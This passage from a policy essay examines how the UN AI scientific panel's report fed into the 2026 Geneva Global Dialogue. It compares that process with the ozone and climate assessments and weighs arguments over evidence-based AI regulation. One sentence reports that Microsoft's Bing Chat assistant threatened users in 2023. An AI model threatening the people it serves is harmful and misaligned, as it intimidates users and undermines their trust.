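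Nobody appears to have published a survey, an interview study or a systematic citation count of how policymakers use either series. The OECD does something similar for its own AI policy website, listing governments and institutions that cite it and quoting the passages. According to one entry, a European Commission portal treats the OECD's AI recommendation as a reference for people working on digital government. The OECD has little reason to look for people who ignored its work, and the list shows only citations, not effects on policy. Still, such a list takes little effort to compile and gives researchers a place to start.

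Both AI secretariats could keep such a list. An independent team could then interview officials in, say, twenty countries about specific decisions and ask to see the drafts. The team should include ministries that never mention the reports, because officials there could explain what was missing from them.

### What came out of the Geneva Dialogue?

The UN panel had a better opportunity than Bengio's team had in Paris, because the General Assembly made the presentation of its report part of the Global Dialogue's programme. Delegations from 163 countries attended in July 2026, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. (The EU's diplomatic service had put the number of countries above 170.)

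On a page about their summary, the UN lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries gain capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
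- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for them to meet.

The point about capacity matches one of the panel's main findings, but governments had already ranked capacity-building first in their written submissions. Most of them probably wrote those submissions before they could have read the report, so the panel may have strengthened a view they already held. None of the four points addresses the panel's central warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

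António Guterres used the report more directly, in a political argument he made within a week of its publication. In his opening speech, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Setting the Scene*, he drew three warnings from it, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He told delegates that a machine-made lie can now persuade as well as the truth, which is very close to the panel's finding on persuasion.

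Guterres's proposals draw less on the panel's work. He had launched an initiative on AI's environmental footprint two weeks earlier, before the panel published, and he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the panel is not allowed to study. He also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would test any system that children can access, under independent oversight, prevent it from making sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human help. The panel's figures on deepfakes of children support the pledge, but Guterres presented it as building on work by the UN, its member states and others.

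"We already have the scientific evidence," the Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, said of the panel's report, according to the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) likewise argue that researchers, civil society groups and affected communities had documented many of AI's harms long before the Geneva meeting, but they add that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into commitments. They want it to separate questions that need more deliberation from well-documented harms, and to press for mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits on those harms.

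This criticism is good where the evidence is strong. Another report on sexualised deepfakes of children will add little, because few governments doubt that they are harmful. The criticism applies less well to biological misuse, because the panel could not establish how much AI helps an attacker, and a convincing answer might change what governments do.

The next Dialogue will be a better test. It meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. If the co-chairs circulated a draft of the common understandings before the panel's next report and another afterwards, anyone could compare the two to see which findings had led to changes.

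### What the ozone and climate assessments had

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Over the next decade, several countries made their own assessments, and the results kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. When governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985, they agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

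About 150 scientists then produced a joint international assessment, published in 1986 and sponsored by NASA, UN agencies and others. Negotiators now had one account to argue from instead of several. In September 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The assessment was only one cause of the agreement. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and American manufacturers, who expected limits at home, preferred rules that also applied to their foreign competitors.

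The link is clearer after 1987, because the Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, and expert panels had to report to them before each review. The panels reported in 1989. The following year, governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Some panels also studied substitutes, with help from industry engineers, so governments knew which uses could stop and how soon.

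The IPCC's first report, in August 1990, had a more limited effect. It stated with certainty that human emissions were increasing greenhouse gas concentrations, and calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to keep the gas at its existing concentration. That December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, which governments adopted in May 1992. Its objective was to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a safe level, which addressed the problem the report had described. But governments accepted no binding cuts, and rich countries only aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

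The General Assembly had asked the IPCC in 1988 for advice on what a climate convention might contain, so even in this case the report did not create the demand for a treaty.

AI has no equivalent of the review in the Montreal Protocol. Even if a government accepts every finding in the UN panel's next report, it will not have to change or reconsider any rule at the Dialogue. The thresholds promised in Seoul could have filled this gap, so their disappearance is a bigger setback for the reports than any missing citation.

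AI also lacks a good quantity to regulate. Negotiators could limit tonnes of CFCs because scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne would destroy. Governments can measure the computing power used to build a model, but nobody can estimate how much harm a given amount will cause. Velasco and colleagues attribute the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope, while AI policy ranges from children's chatbots to cyberattacks. CFC manufacturers could also sell replacement chemicals, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

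A few companies in two countries make most of the leading AI models, much as a few companies in a few countries made most CFCs. In that respect AI looks more like ozone than climate. If the governments of those two countries wanted an agreement, it would need to bind far fewer firms than a climate treaty does.

### Does asking for more evidence delay regulation?

A government can also use a careful report as a reason to wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change all insisted that the science was not yet good enough. The paper invites readers to guess the sources of three quotations: a doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against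 climate action, and members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024.

The similarity between the quotations proves little, because people can sincerely ask for more evidence and be right. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the existing evidence leans towards reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and a technology can work well until it suddenly fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches. Any report that summarises the published research will have the same gaps.

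Others argue that thin evidence leads to bad rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill, SB 1047, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants governments to understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems, before they regulate it. Otherwise they might restrict a model for giving out information that anyone can find with a search engine. Similarly, a labour minister in a country like Denmark who relied on the American figures for young workers might write an expensive rule that the country doesn't need.

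Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, such as by requiring them to register models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to adopt reporting rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025, while the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

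This distinction removes much of the disagreement. The paper most criticises seventeen researchers' call for evidence-based policy, yet those researchers had also asked for a registry and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role. California moved in the same direction a year after Newsom's veto, when he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

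Reporting rules are not enough, however, when a harm cannot be undone. A government that waits for incident reports before deciding whether to restrict an open-weight model will decide too late, because released weights cannot be recalled. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to such cases. Governments agreed to limit CFCs before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, and the treaty scheduled expert reviews so that the limits could change. An AI rule with a review date tied to the next assessment would do less damage if it turned out to be wrong, and the assessment would inform a specific decision.
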